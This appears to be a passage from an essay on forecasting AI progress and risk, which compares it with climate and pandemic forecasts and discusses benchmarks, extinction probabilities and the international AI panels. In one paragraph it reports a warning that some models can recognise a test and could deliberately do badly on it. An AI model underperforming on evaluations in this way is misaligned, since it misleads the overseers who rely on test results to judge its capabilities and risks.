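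People also agree less about what the date in an AI forecast refers to. Climate scientists may differ by a tenth of a degree on how much the world has warmed, but they all mean temperature. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96 percent. Under the question's rules, a machine only had to do well in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent but thought the definition was so weak that the answer meant little for policy.

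They prefer forecasts of specific milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, because these are easier to check. Such checks have shown that experts can be much too cautious. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The experts' median forecast was that the best AI would solve 55 percent of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent by spring 2026. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much earlier than many experts had predicted.

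The FrontierMath forecast was too late, as was the IPCC's old end-of-century date for an ice-free summer. A government that relies on such a date may have no time left to prepare, so choosing a later date is not always the responsible response to the failed Arctic dates.

A high test score doesn't mean that a disaster is close. The United Nations panel warns that AI may have memorised published answers, and that some models can recognise a test and could deliberately do badly on it. The milestones that are easiest to check may therefore be the least useful for judging danger. AGI sounds like a more important milestone, but it is hard to check whether it has been reached.

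The World Economic Forum advises people who give warnings to include a time horizon and propose a solution. A forecaster can include a time horizon without implying that everything changes on one date by giving probabilities for several different years. The climate campaigner suggests looking for preparations that would help in any scenario, which makes the exact date less important.

Countdown slogans are also less useful when few people make the decisions. Climate campaigners were trying to influence billions of people who burn fuel, as well as governments. An AI campaign mainly needs to reach a few companies and the governments that could regulate them. Public pressure may still matter, and the campaigner thinks AI safety lacks a broad enough movement. But in an Anthropic survey that the campaigner cites, 64 percent of people were worried about losing jobs and only 27 percent about AI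 escaping human control, so a countdown to superintelligence would address the less common fear.

### Forecasters with a stake

The rule that scientists should correct misuse early assumes they want people to understand the figure. Many people who make AI forecasts work for companies that could benefit from a misunderstanding. Shumer told his readers he had spent six years building an AI company and investing in others. He urged them to pay for the best AI models and to follow him on social media for advice about which to use. He quoted Amodei as predicting that AI "will" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, although Amodei had said "could".

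Insiders can still be right. They see new models before anyone else, and Shumer's account of how programmers' work was changing may have been accurate. Pandemic advisers had conflicts of interest too. In both cases, forecasters should disclose their interests, and people without a stake should check their claims. Claims about AI are harder to check because, according to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive only the test data that companies choose to share.

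AI forecasters have some advantages in correcting mistakes, because a small group can edit its own website without asking governments. Seven months after publishing its scenario, Kokotajlo's group added a note explaining what it had meant by 2027, while the IPCC never officially corrected "twelve years". But AI forecasts go out of date so quickly that even seven months is a long time, and no institution is responsible for correcting figures that companies, bloggers and journalists have repeated.

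A more fundamental difference is that an AI forecast can help make itself come true. Bengio and colleagues write that training a leading model costs about $500 million for computing power alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If these investments don't earn enough, companies may cut their spending, and progress will slow. Progress therefore depends partly on what investors expect, which forecasts can influence. The United Nations panel puts spending by the largest cloud computing companies at about $150 billion in 2023 and a projected $770 billion in 2026.

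An AI forecast can be one of the causes of the outcome it predicts. Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of automating research by 2030 if investment stays level, and a 50 percent chance if it doubles. A forecaster who publishes 50 percent and persuades investors to double their spending has given the right probability, and so has one who publishes 30 percent and leaves investment unchanged.

A pandemic warning usually encourages people to prevent what it describes. An AI warning may persuade a government to slow development down, but it may also persuade a company or rival country to speed it up. Stating a condition such as "if investment continues to grow" is accurate but helps less here, because the forecast may be one of the reasons investment grows.

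### Explaining revisions

Climate scientists can explain a revision in detail because they know what went into the figure. When the carbon budget for 1.5°C shrank, Forster and colleagues could say how much of the change came from emissions and how much from a better understanding of aerosols. AI forecasters can do something similar by saying whether a revision comes from new data, a different model, a different definition or a new opinion.

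Researchers could also borrow the method that Hausfather and colleagues used to test old temperature projections, which separated wrong guesses about emissions from wrong physics. They would first check whether computing power grew as the forecaster assumed, and then whether AI improved as much as expected given that computing power. The method would work less well for AI, because the efficiency gains are uncertain and the tests keep changing. The United Nations panel notes that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

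The definition of AGI needs the most attention. If a forecaster moves an AGI forecast from 2030 to 2032 and also makes the definition stricter, the new date is weak evidence that progress has slowed. The forecaster could solve this by also giving an updated date for the old definition.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are far too unreliable for governments to use. A probability can have three kinds of support, and they find that these estimates have none.

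Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases, as an insurer does from how often similar drivers have crashed. But nothing like extinction by AI has happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine from comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution. Epidemiologists have more relevant cases to use, and Britain can estimate the likelihood of a pandemic partly because several have already happened.

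A probability can also come from theory. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity will hit Earth, even though nobody has seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. AI risk depends on future inventions and political decisions, which don't follow a comparable law.

The remaining support for an AI forecast is the forecaster's judgement, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

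Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's record can't settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On a common scoring rule, the better forecaster's average advantage is then around 0.0001 points. Luck causes much larger differences. With a variance of about 0.1 in the scores, the typical error in an average over 100 million forecasts is

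√(0.1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 0.00003,

so it takes a record of roughly that length to show which forecaster is better. Another common rule would need about a trillion forecasts.

This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's choice between 1 percent and one in a million. It is weaker against people who put the near-term risk at 30 percent. Their view usually implies high probabilities for earlier steps, such as the automation of AI research by a certain year, and others can score those predictions. A Metaculus employee made a similar point in reply, writing that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they call it hype.

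In the same reply, the employee argued that words are no improvement on numbers, because calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. The employee noted that while experts and officials contradicted one another in the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus users raised the probability of an invasion from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent by 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can do well when informative evidence keeps arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for geopolitics, but they object that such evidence hardly exists for extinction.

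A reader pointed out a more serious weakness in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they can know what increases the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, because a democratic government must justify such limits to the public. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the danger. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader wanted policies that would also help if the risk were high, and some policies could help in only one of those cases.

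Both men have since worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI is transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, but that people can keep it under control. They expected its economic and social effects to unfold over decades, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They recommended that governments focus on making society more resilient. This is consistent with their 2024 advice, since better protection against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful whatever the chance of extinction.

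### The argument from past false alarms

Some people who think fears about AI are exaggerated point to earlier fears that came to nothing, such as overpopulation and global cooling. They could also cite bird flu and the ice-free Arctic. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that people can't judge the next danger from one false alarm. People have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. A critic who uses false alarms as a guide would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had done so or could.

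He admitted that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This proves that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't make superintelligence any more likely.

The pandemics support Alexander's view. In February 2020, swine flu was a recent false alarm about another respiratory virus. It was a much closer comparison for COVID-19 than climate change is for AI, yet anyone who relied on it would have been badly misled. Critics also can't work out a failure rate from the best-known cases, because many of them became well known by failing. Even if nine out of ten warnings of disaster were false, a new warning would still have a 10 percent chance of being right, which is high if the disaster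 is large enough.

Past failures count against new forecasts that use the same method. Maslowski's Arctic dates came from extrapolating a short period of rapid change, and some forecasts of AI progress do the same. That is a good reason to distrust a precise date, early or late, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

### The IPCC and the AI panels

Two international efforts assess AI roughly as the IPCC assesses climate change. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member panel on AI in 2025. United Nations University (2025) notes that people often compare the panel with the IPCC.

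The IPCC uses two standard scales to describe its findings. The confidence scale reflects how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The likelihood scale gives probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. The IPCC can therefore report low confidence in a finding without assigning it a low probability.

Bengio and colleagues call all four of their AI scenarios "plausible" without saying how probable a scenario must be to count as plausible. Readers are likely to interpret the word in very different ways, as they do with "common". The United Nations panel describes its uncertainty in ordinary sentences, saying, for example, that science can't yet establish whether time saved on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies.

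The confidence scale would suit AI better than the likelihood scale. Experts can agree that the evidence on a question is thin without inventing a probability, and readers could see from one report to the next whether the evidence had improved. Likelihoods are appropriate where forecasters have a track record, as they do with test scores. Likelihoods for extinction would be open to the objection that Narayanan and Kapoor made.

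However, standard terms make reports harder to read, and government delegates sometimes use them as bargaining tools when they meet to adopt an IPCC report. They also did not prevent the misuse of RCP8.5, because the IPCC applied its likelihood scale to findings but assigned no likelihoods to the emissions scenarios. An AI panel that copied the scale would repeat this omission unless it also assigned probabilities to its scenarios.

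The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI conference take on a role similar to the IPCC's. According to the paper, the IPCC had produced six main assessments in 37 years, each after several rounds of outside review. The best AI score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 19 to 88 percent in less than a year and a half. The AI panels have to publish faster, which leaves less time for review.

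The United Nations (2026) expects its panel's first full report in 2027. The panel also plans short briefs on urgent subjects between its annual reports, which could let it correct a misquoted figure much sooner than the IPCC could. However, the topics it has suggested so far, such as child safety and the environment, don't include forecasts of AI progress.
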